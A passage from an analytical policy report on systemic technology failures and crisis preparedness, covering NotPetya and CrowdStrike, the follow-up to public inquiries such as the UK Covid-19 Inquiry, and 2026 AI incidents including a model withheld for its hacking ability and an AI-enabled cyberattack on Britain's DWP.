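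Customers' operating profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of the typical company's profit rate. Crosignani and colleagues convert this into a total loss of $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported. The $7.3 billion estimate is very uncertain, because the study's standard error implies that the fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 points, which would put the total between less than $1 billion and about $14 billion. The study also leaves out governments, hospitals, private companies and all firms in Ukraine, so neither the estimate nor the reported losses cover the full damage.

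The clearest result is that customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry saw profits fall by 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable fall. The researchers found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Customers got through by using cash reserves and bank credit lines, and they did not cut jobs or investment. Crosignani and colleagues point out that the economy was growing at the time. If banks had been refusing credit, as in 2008, more customers might have had to stop work.

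### Was it an act of war?

Merck had insurance against "all risks" to its property, up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible, and the policies explicitly covered damage to computer data. But they excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Most of the insurers refused to pay on the grounds that Russia was probably behind NotPetya.

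Merck sued in 2018. At the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting the case, with nearly $700 million at stake. An insurance trade association supported them, arguing that the exclusion covered any unfriendly act by a state. Merck's supporters, including law professors, replied that insurers and governments had long understood the exclusion's wording to mean armed force. The trial judge had ruled for Merck, noting that insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years and had never changed the wording. The appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023.

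The state's supreme court took up the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled confidentially before it ruled, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). S&P Global reported that the food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich.

Merck waited more than six years for a final answer on its NotPetya insurance claim, too long for insurance to help a weaker company survive. The rulings also depended on old policy wording that insurers were free to replace. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has since told its members to exclude severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. After another attack like NotPetya, more victims may ask their governments for money.

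### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel. New versions of the program go through lengthy testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules for recognising new attacks. These files contain data rather than code, and in 2024 they went to customers without a staged release.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a version of Falcon released that February. This version added a type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The rule type's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. At first, nobody noticed because every rule that CrowdStrike tested or released accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never had to look it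 up.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules for its Falcon security software, one of which required a specific value for the 21st item in a list. The list had only 20 items, so Falcon read an invalid memory address and crashed Windows. Falcon should have checked that the item existed before reading it. The tool that approved new rules should also have caught the error, but it wrongly treated all 21 items as present.

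CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and a corrected one 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, the faulty file had reached 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). But these included many of the machines that run critical services. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and government agencies, and the effects continued into the following week, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

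The corrected file could not help a computer that crashed as it started up. Someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, GeekWire explained. Many machines also had encrypted disks, so technicians first had to find a separate recovery key for each one.

CrowdStrike had to correct only one file, however many customers it had, but the time needed to repair the machines depended on how many there were, how long each one took and how many technicians were working on them. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines needed about 2.1 million hours of work, or roughly 1,200 people working for a year. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again, which is close to complete because the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

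### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

Online services fail differently because the supplier runs the software on its own servers. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams messaging services failed in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received 7.8 million reports, though this is a count of complaints, not affected users.

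*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that a recent server update and a hidden bug overwhelmed servers whose capacity had already been reduced by an unrelated problem. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack. Customers had no machines to repair, so service could return to all of them without a technician visiting each one, but they could only wait for Microsoft to fix the fault.

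### Remedies, and the case for large vendors

A staged release sends an update to a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged releases for its rule files and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Staging leaves some customers waiting longer for protection against the attack that a new rule detects. It would not have stopped NotPetya, because the M.E.Doc backdoors went undetected for more than two months and would have passed every stage.

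Customers can limit the damage from a hijacked update by giving administrators powerful access only when they need it. Banks guesses that this would have cut Maersk's losses from 55,000 machines to 400 or 500. Limiting administrators' access would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because the faulty program needed its privileges to work.

Spare suppliers help in both cases, and the study of customers of firms hit by NotPetya offers some evidence of this. A hospital could run one security product on half its computers and another on the rest, though it would have to train staff on both. But a second supplier is little use if both depend on the same cloud company.

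Maersk's improvised manual fallback worked well. The company's plans had combined continuing the business with restoring the computers, and nobody had considered losing every computer at once. Maersk later separated the two, so that the people planning how to continue the business must assume that they have no technology at all.

Governments have begun to impose duties on large suppliers because customers cannot inspect these companies themselves. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors inspect technology companies that they designate as critical to finance. If a company ignores their recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service. That threat is much less credible against a supplier that most banks could not replace than against a small one.

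The best argument against breaking up this dependence is that a large vendor protects its customers better than they could protect themselves. It can patch millions of machines in an hour without waiting for each customer to act. It can also move work between sites. After drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon locations.

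Gioino's figures give this argument some support. Setting the pandemic years aside, outages in Downdetector's American and British data have fallen since about 2022. The research director of Downdetector's parent company said it was largely a coincidence that Microsoft's outage and failures at American air traffic control, Chase bank and Apple happened within a week. Senator Mark Warner instead blamed organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI tools now find faster than companies can fix them. Downdetector's data don't show what causes an outage, so they cannot settle this disagreement. Microsoft mentioned a recent update in its explanation, but Haranas does not say whether it was a security fix.

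Even if large vendors fail less often, their failures can do more harm. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own system and lose it for five days a year, at different times. Together they lose 500 hospital-days, but neighbouring hospitals can take urgent patients. If all 100 share a supplier that fails for one day a year, they lose only 100 hospital-days, but no neighbour has a working system that day. Sharing a supplier is better for services that can wait a day, such as payroll, and may be worse for emergency care.

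### Dependence on a few AI providers

AI adds to this dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply most of the world's rented cloud computing, and leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run models in these companies' data centres. A company that uses one developer's model and keeps another's as a spare may therefore depend on the same cloud for both. Haranas counts several outages of Anthropic's Claude and one of Google's Gemini among the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026. He also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers affected by Microsoft's November outage, but this doesn't show that their models stopped working, since they may only have lost office software.

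These cases show that the main AI services fail, but they don't show how many hospitals or banks would stop operating if one of them did. Gioino notes that no American agency publishes even a running count of outages. Regulators could require critical services to report which models and cloud providers they use, as Congress required firms to report derivative trades after the 2008 financial crisis.

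How quickly customers recover would depend on what the AI had been doing. A chatbot that stops answering because of a fault on the developer's servers can return for everyone once the developer fixes it, as Microsoft's email did. An AI agent that can change files and settings is closer to CrowdStrike's program. If a bad update made agents delete records at thousands of companies, the developer could withdraw the update in an hour, but each company would still have to find and undo the changes. Companies can reduce this risk by giving agents temporary, narrow permissions, as Maersk now does with its administrators.

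Staged release is harder for AI models because a faulty model may not crash. CrowdStrike can stop a release when computers go offline, but a model that has become slightly worse at reading medical scans still returns plausible answers. Its developer would have to compare those answers with known correct ones to notice the decline, and might not see a rare error until the update had reached every user.

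A provider can also withdraw a model on purpose, as Anthropic did with two models under a US government order in June 2026. Customers then have no repair to wait for. They need a substitute they have already tested, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers is the most secure substitute because nobody can recall it. But its developer can't repair it remotely either, so a hospital that kept one for emergencies would have to install every fix itself.

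## Why inquiries after a crisis rarely change preparedness

Officials had often heard of the remedy long before the crisis. American auditors described slow patching in 1989, and British advisers recommended buying gowns in 2019. A disaster can get such ideas into a law or a budget, but only briefly, and inquiries often report too late.

### A short period for reform

A focusing event is a rare, visible shock that draws political attention and makes reform possible for a time. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments act when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal and politicians have a reason to support it, all at the same time. Within days, a shock can make people recognise a problem and give politicians a reason to support reform, but it cannot supply a workable proposal, so the reforms that follow tend to be ones somebody had already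 worked out.

Cholera killed 14,137 Londoners in 1849 and 10,738 in 1854, according to *Americans are better preppers than their government* (Mukunda, 2026). The Metropolitan Board of Works wanted to rebuild London's sewers but had no money, and Parliament argued over who should pay. In the hot summer of 1858, the smell of the Thames filled the Palace of Westminster. On 15 July the chancellor, Benjamin Disraeli, introduced a bill that let the board borrow £3 million, which Londoners would repay through a tax over 40 years. The bill became law in 18 days.

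The board already existed and knew what it wanted to build, so it lacked only the money. A sewer also keeps working after politicians lose interest, whereas stockpiled masks expire.

The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public interest in a problem fades. People are first alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, then gradually realise what the solution would cost. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another problem. Downs thought that the agencies and programmes founded during the enthusiasm would usually survive, but several that governments founded after the financial crisis and the pandemic have since shrunk or closed.

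An official inquiry can outlast the enthusiasm for reform. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report in July 2024, more than four years after Britain's first lockdown, and its seventh, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), on 19 November 2026. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, six months before its own Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported. Legislators may fix the wrong cause if they move that fast, but if a report takes four years, its recommendations need new support.

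### What voters reward

Elected officials might keep preparing after attention fades if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

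Federal budgets fit this pattern. From 1985 to 2010, the US government spent 3% of its disaster funds on preparedness and 97% on relief, according to a researcher named Bechtel in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

Other estimates of the saving are lower than $15. Mukunda cites the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated in October 2026 that a dollar of flood protection would prevent $3 to $4 of flood damage over 30 years, not counting deaths and injuries. The National Institute of Building Sciences puts the saving from federal mitigation grants since 1995 at $6 per dollar. Even the lowest figure is a good return, but the savings take decades to add up. If savings of $3 to $4 came evenly over 30 years, only 40 to 53 cents would come within a four-year presidential term, which a president who looked no further than the next election would count as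 a loss.

The finding about voters is open to doubt because preparedness spending was so small that its effect on votes would be hard to detect even if voters valued it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true, because a person may favour flood defences when polled and still not think, on election day, about a flood that never happened. Bechtel's findings suggest that people oppose preparedness because they lack information about its advantages, rather than experience with disasters. If so, politicians could win some credit by explaining what the money prevents.

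Nobody can produce such an estimate for an AI shock, so an official would have a harder time persuading a finance ministry to fund preparation for one.

### Who checks the follow-up

In Britain, ministers who accept an inquiry's recommendations have seldom had to show Parliament that they carried them out. *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*, a 2017 release from the Institute for Government think tank, reports that select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. It puts government spending on public inquiries at £639 million over 30 years.

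The best of the six concerned the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, where poor hospital care had harmed many patients. The health committee held its own investigation. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* reports that the health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later.

Committees followed up six of the 68 inquiries, but departments can carry out recommendations without that scrutiny, so some of the other 62 may have led to change. Without follow-up, the public has no easy way to find out how many did.

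In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said that before the pandemic Parliament had played no role in checking whether the country was ready for many of its major risks. Its last report on pandemic risk was more than ten years old.

Follow-up on inquiry recommendations has improved in some respects. The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) warned of repeated mistakes. In reply, ministers promised to examine how to make their handling of recommendations more transparent. The UK Government's *Public inquiry recommendations and the government's response* now lists recommendations made since 2024 and describes a dashboard for each inquiry. But ministers still assess their own progress, and the response to the Covid-19 Inquiry shows how much depends on that assessment.

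### What happened to Hallett's recommendations

Hallett's first report made ten recommendations and gave the four UK governments six months to respond. All four met the deadline in January 2025. She told reporters she expected governments to act on all ten and that the most important was a new independent body, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

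The table compares seven of the recommendations with the UK government's actions, as described in its July 2025 update and in a progress report a year later, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists the recommendations in full.

| What Hallett asked for | What the UK government had done by July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| One ministerial committee on major emergencies, with the prime minister or deputy as chair | Set up the committee, with another Cabinet minister as chair |
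| An end to the system in which one department leads on each major risk | Kept the system, but made the Cabinet Office joint leader on the largest risks |
| Risk assessment based on a range of scenarios | Began reviewing its method, with changes to follow from 2027 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held one in 2025 and proposed a large exercise every year from 2026 to 2030 |
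| A public report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six | Allowed itself up to 12 months for the report |
| Red teams from outside government to challenge plans | Had a red team test its 2026 review of 23 response capabilities |
| An independent statutory body to assess preparedness | Declined, and piloted panels of outside experts |

Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, had three main days and included the devolved governments and local resilience forums. Its initial findings informed the March 2026 pandemic strategy, so they influenced policy much sooner than those of Exercise Cygnus. But the Cabinet Office did not expect to publish the full report until winter 2026. The exercise was scheduled to end by November 2025, so under Hallett's timetable the report would have been due by February 2026 and an action plan by May. As after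 Cygnus, the delay matters most to people outside central government, such as care home managers.

The government's defence of its lead departments is reasonable. It says that in a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply while the Cabinet Office coordinated everyone else. Moving all of this to the centre would duplicate work and confuse people about whom to call. Joint leadership partly answers Hallett's objection that the health department could not run a crisis that affected schools, borders and the whole economy. How well it does so depends on how duties are divided, and the guidance that sets out each department's duties has been delayed from the end of 2025 to autumn 2026.

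In July 2025 the government classed the recommendation for a single ministerial committee as closed. The user guide for the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) defines "closed" as fully implemented. Yet Hallett had asked for the leader or deputy leader of each government to chair its committee, and the UK committee's chair, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, was neither. The difference matters because a prime minister can settle disputes between departments that another minister cannot. The previous committee of ministers on these risks had stopped meeting.

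A Lords committee had proposed a version of the independent body that Hallett prioritised in 2021, before her inquiry reported. Its Office for Preparedness and Resilience would have set standards and audited the government's readiness, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The government told Hallett it agreed that independent scrutiny was needed but said it already received this from auditors, parliamentary committees and expert groups. Its new panels will have chairs from outside government, and it has promised to publish their conclusions unless they must be kept secret.

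The panels could do much of what Hallett wanted, but the Cabinet Office arranges them through its own training academy, and a later minister could end them without asking Parliament. They were due to start work in April 2026, but that July's progress report still described the full programme as launching after a pilot.

In November 2026 another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, judged that the government "appears complacent". Its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), criticises plans that deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, when several could strike together. The committee also found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected. Hallett had called the system "labyrinthine" two years earlier. Bereaved families no longer rely on official accounts of progress, and in September Covid-19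 Bereaved Families for Justice UK announced its own tracker in *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*.

New Zealand's response shows why accepting an inquiry's recommendations is a poor measure of change. The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) announces that ministers accepted all 63 recommendations "in some form", with 21 accepted in full, 36 in principle and six in part. Ministers chose to review an existing health law instead of writing a pandemic law. They did make one promise that outsiders can easily check, which is to publish, within five working days, the advice behind any major decision on individual rights in a future pandemic.

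### American reviews that never started or stopped early

The United States has held no national inquiry into COVID-19. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a bipartisan commission. It reported in July 2004, and that December Congress passed a law reorganising the intelligence agencies. Senators from both parties proposed a similar commission on the pandemic, but Congress never set one up. Philip Zelikow, who had directed the staff of the 9/11 commission, instead led a private group of experts that published its findings in 2023. The group could interview willing witnesses but could not compel testimony or documents. A House subcommittee had that power but divided along party lines over what had gone wrong.

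The government did set up a standing body to investigate cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work the next year with members from federal agencies and private companies. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. In 2024 the cyber board reported that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Soon afterwards, Microsoft linked part of its senior executives' pay to security.

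In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had broken into American telephone companies.

The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some members worked for firms that competed with those under review. It also never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies hid a backdoor in a supplier's software updates, although Biden's order had made that its first assignment. Congress could have fixed these problems by giving the board its own statute and staff. Because the board existed only under an executive order, the department could end its work in a day.

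### Bank rules after the memory faded

Lawmakers and regulators can also weaken reforms after they become law. The Dodd-Frank Act required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion of assets. Medium-sized banks complained that the rules were costly and that their failure would not endanger the financial system. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, was among those who made this case to Congress. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and left the Fed to decide how strictly to treat banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The next year, the Fed relaxed several of its requirements for these banks.

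Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. When depositors noticed the losses in March 2023, they rushed to withdraw their money.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its review and published it that April. He blamed the bank's managers first, then the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and insist on fixes. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Barr also concluded that the relaxed rules, and a change in attitude at the top of the Fed, had made supervisors less assertive.

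Silicon Valley Bank was exempt from a rule that makes banks hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. By one calculation, under the rules before 2019 it would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have forced it to act. Meeting the requirement would not have covered the run, which was far larger and faster than the withdrawals the rule assumes. The Fed's stress tests might not have helped either, because the harshest scenario at the time assumed falling interest rates.

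Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was the work of one board member, that his colleagues had not reviewed it before publication, and that it relied on a limited number of interviews with unnamed people. She asked for an independent investigation and said supervisors had needed to use their existing powers better. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, denied that they had caused the failure. He was defending his own record, but the 31 findings give the two critics some support, because supervisors already knew of many problems. The evidence that looser rules contributed is fairly good, but it does not show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

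The period for reform after the failure was short. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 Barr announced a milder increase of about 9% for the biggest banks. Neither version took effect, and in 2025 Bowman took over Barr's post.

### Reforms that lasted

The main capital standards from the financial crisis have survived much better. Under the Basel III agreement of 2010, a bank must have common equity worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, up from 2%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. If a bank uses part of its buffer, limits on its dividends and bonuses take effect automatically. National regulators put the standards into binding rules, banks calculate their ratios every quarter, and any government that abandoned the standards would have to explain itself to the others. But the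 standards can still be inadequate. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until it failed, because a bank of its size did not have to deduct the fall in the market value of its bonds from its capital.

The dollar swap lines have needed even less political support, because no legislature has to renew them. The central banks also use them for small sums in quiet years, so their staff know the procedure when a crisis comes.

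Air accident investigation is the oldest of these arrangements. Under an international convention, its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the NTSB investigates every civil air accident, with permanent staff and the power to demand evidence. Lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes witnesses more willing to help. The Department of Transportation must reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. The NTSB keeps each recommendation open and publishes its judgment of the reply, so the public can see when officials ignore one.

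Even this system cannot force a change. The NTSB, which also investigates rail accidents, had called since about 1970 for equipment that automatically stops a train before a collision. Congress required it only in 2008, weeks after a train collision killed 25 people in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. Railways finished installing it in 2020, five years after the original deadline. The crash was a focusing event, as Kingdon would expect, and the NTSB contributed by keeping the proposal ready for almost 40 years.

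These three reforms each have a permanent owner, regular use between crises and some legal force. The Cyber Safety Review Board had an owner only while the department wanted one, reviewed a handful of incidents and could not require anyone to respond. Legal force is not enough without regular use. The Office of Financial Research has a statute and a permanent place in the government but has lost much of its staff, perhaps because few people outside the financial regulators would notice the work it dropped. Britain's clinical research network has lasted because hospitals use it every year.

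With so few cases, other explanations are possible. Airlines want passengers to trust flying, so they have a reason to support investigators, and central banks don't depend on annual votes for their money. A reform may last mainly because a powerful group benefits from it. But that probably isn't the full explanation, because bank capital rules have lasted even though banks have fought for years to weaken them.

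By the same measures, Britain's changes since the pandemic are mixed. Annual exercises would put the plans to regular use, as long as ministers keep holding them. The expert panels and the new ministerial committee have no statutory basis. A review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which governs emergency planning, is due to report in March 2027 and could recommend firmer duties.

Mengesha and colleagues call Britain's review of its response capabilities the only current official route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis. They found no body responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, which would cost very little.

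## AI incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In three episodes in 2026, a government or a developer had to act quickly because of what AI systems could do. Anthropic held back a model that was unusually good at hacking. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In November, an attack took much of Britain's benefits system offline, and the prime minister said the attackers had used AI. None was a catastrophe, so they test the early stages of a response, such as noticing a problem and finding the legal power to act, but not how well a country would cope with an AI shock that overwhelmed its services.

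### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing programme instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic noticed the danger itself and acted without any order. No American statute required it to ask permission to release a model, so officials depended largely on what the company told them.

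The skills that help an attacker break into a program can also help its owner repair it. Restricting the model gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a similar one. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If other developers' models kept to the trend, they would have caught up by about November.

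Anthropic itself shortened the head start on 9 June by launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. To stop attackers, the company now relied on filters that sent some requests to a weaker model, instead of limiting access to a short list of customers.

Repairs have been slow. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Even if maintainers had fixed all 217 in one month, they would need almost two years at that pace to fix the rest.

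The ledger may make the gap look worse than it is, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the entry. Most flaws also never hurt anyone. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of public flaws, which would be roughly 70 of the 4,866. But nobody knows in advance which 70, and a model that is good at exploiting flaws makes it easier for attackers to try them all.

The main shortage is of people to write, test and install the fixes. Microsoft, which has a large staff for this, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to the journalist Brian Krebs. But many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. Glasswing greatly increased the number of reports they receive, and without more maintainers, a longer head start would have helped less than its length suggests.

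### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later.

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad. Congress wrote the current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, mainly with goods and technical knowledge in mind, but two features make it unusually quick to use against an AI model. First, the Commerce Department can tell a single company that a particular product now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. Second, the act treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online customers cannot easily check each one's nationality, so a restriction on foreign access may leave it little choice but to switch a model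 off for everyone.

It is less clear that the statute applies. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not its parameters, so a court might doubt that the developer had exported the model. Anthropic would have had trouble getting a quick ruling because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency. As in 2008, officials who needed to act within days used an old power designed for something else.

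Earlier that June, an executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

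A licensing system needs an official who can refuse permission and a penalty for going ahead without it. After 12 June, American developers knew that the government could take a model off the market, which made it risky to skip the voluntary step. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI did so. The request did not need legal force, because OpenAI had seen what happened to its competitor.

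The administration can reply that the order covered one company for less than three weeks, that other models stayed on sale, and that a government which learns of a serious danger needs a way to stop it. This is a good defence of a single emergency decision but a weaker one of a standing arrangement, because a licensing statute would normally set out what applicants must show, how long officials may take and how to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported, so outsiders cannot check what standard a model has to meet or whether officials hold every developer to it. The Fed, whose emergency lending in 2008 drew similar complaints, must now report each new programme to Congress within seven days.

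The withdrawal also did little to test customers. If Fable 5 was one of the two models, as seems likely, companies had only had three days to build it into their work and could go back to what they had used the week before.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other government department. Its own staff detected the cyberattack. *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the detection to the night of Thursday 26 November. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) dates it to the Wednesday evening and the shutdown to the next day.

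By Friday morning the department had taken some services offline as a precaution, published a notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), and begun working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems. The department needed no emergency authority to disconnect the computers because it owned them.

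This was a quicker and clearer start than the NHS made in 2017, when hospitals did not know whom to call and a private researcher stopped the worm. It was also an easier case, since one department had to protect its own systems rather than reach 236 trusts.

The shutdown affected many services. *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, a guide from the British charity Citizens Advice, lists Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), the state pension, disability and carers' benefits, and the service for reporting a death. The department said regular payments continued. The Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, an entry in an online incident list, mentions claimants who reported missed or delayed payments but gives no number.

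The department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines and promised not to penalise claimants for anything the attack had prevented them from doing. This worked best for people who already had a claim, while anyone trying to start one had to get through by phone or wait. Most new claims could be backdated to the day the person first tried to claim, but Citizens Advice warned that claims for three disability benefits, including Personal Independence Payment, could not, so people who waited for the website to claim those benefits would lose money.

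Universal Credit was back online by 2 December, after six days, but the online services for pensions and Personal Independence Payment were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The phone lines could handle the demand because payments had not stopped. If the department had also had to shut down the systems that pay pensioners, 600 extra staff would have made little difference, and the government would have needed another way to pay millions of people within days.

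### Did the attackers use AI?

On Monday 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the cyberattack on the British government in two ways in one answer to a committee of senior MPs, as Martin notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). He first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and then said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, uses the more cautious wording, that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI.

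The government published no evidence for either version and did not name a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. Burnham did not explain whether people had used AI to help them carry out the attack or had set an AI agent to do it by itself.

Speed alone is weak evidence that attackers used AI, because NotPetya spread very fast without it. But a worm repeats the same few steps everywhere, while an attacker using AI might, for instance, try a new method on each machine as soon as the last one failed, faster than a human team could type. The word "nature" may refer to something like this. Records from a developer whose model the attackers had used would be even better evidence, if they exist.

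The claim is still plausible. Martin (2026), in *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Burnham told the committee that the Centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Part of that increase could come from labelling, because victims rarely see an attacker's tools and are more likely to suspect AI when the authorities are warning about it.

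The government also had reasons to stress the role of AI. Burnham used the same session to launch his principles for keeping AI under human control, and his office cited the attack as an example of why such work matters. An attack by a new technology is also less embarrassing than one through a neglected weakness, and in January the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not meet its target of protecting every public body from known weaknesses by 2030. The Centre had stressed that AI-assisted attackers were not exploiting new kinds of flaw and that organisations needed to get the basics right.

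AI involvement made little difference to the first week's response, since the department would have disconnected its systems and staffed the phones anyway. It matters more for the later response. If attackers got in through an unpatched flaw, the department needs to patch faster whether a person or an AI found the flaw. But if the attackers relied heavily on one developer's model, that developer may be able to identify their accounts and block the same method elsewhere.

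Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. It was also unclear whether data had been stolen. The department said on 30 November that it had no evidence of losing customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information.

### Canada's breach

A breach in Canada shows why an early statement of that kind is only provisional. On 25 November the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, learned of a breach in the online system that companies use to apply for export permits. Officials took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. The ministry announced the breach on 30 November in its *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), which gave no figures. On 1 December, six days after discovering the breach, it said that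 about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations were affected, according to *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026).

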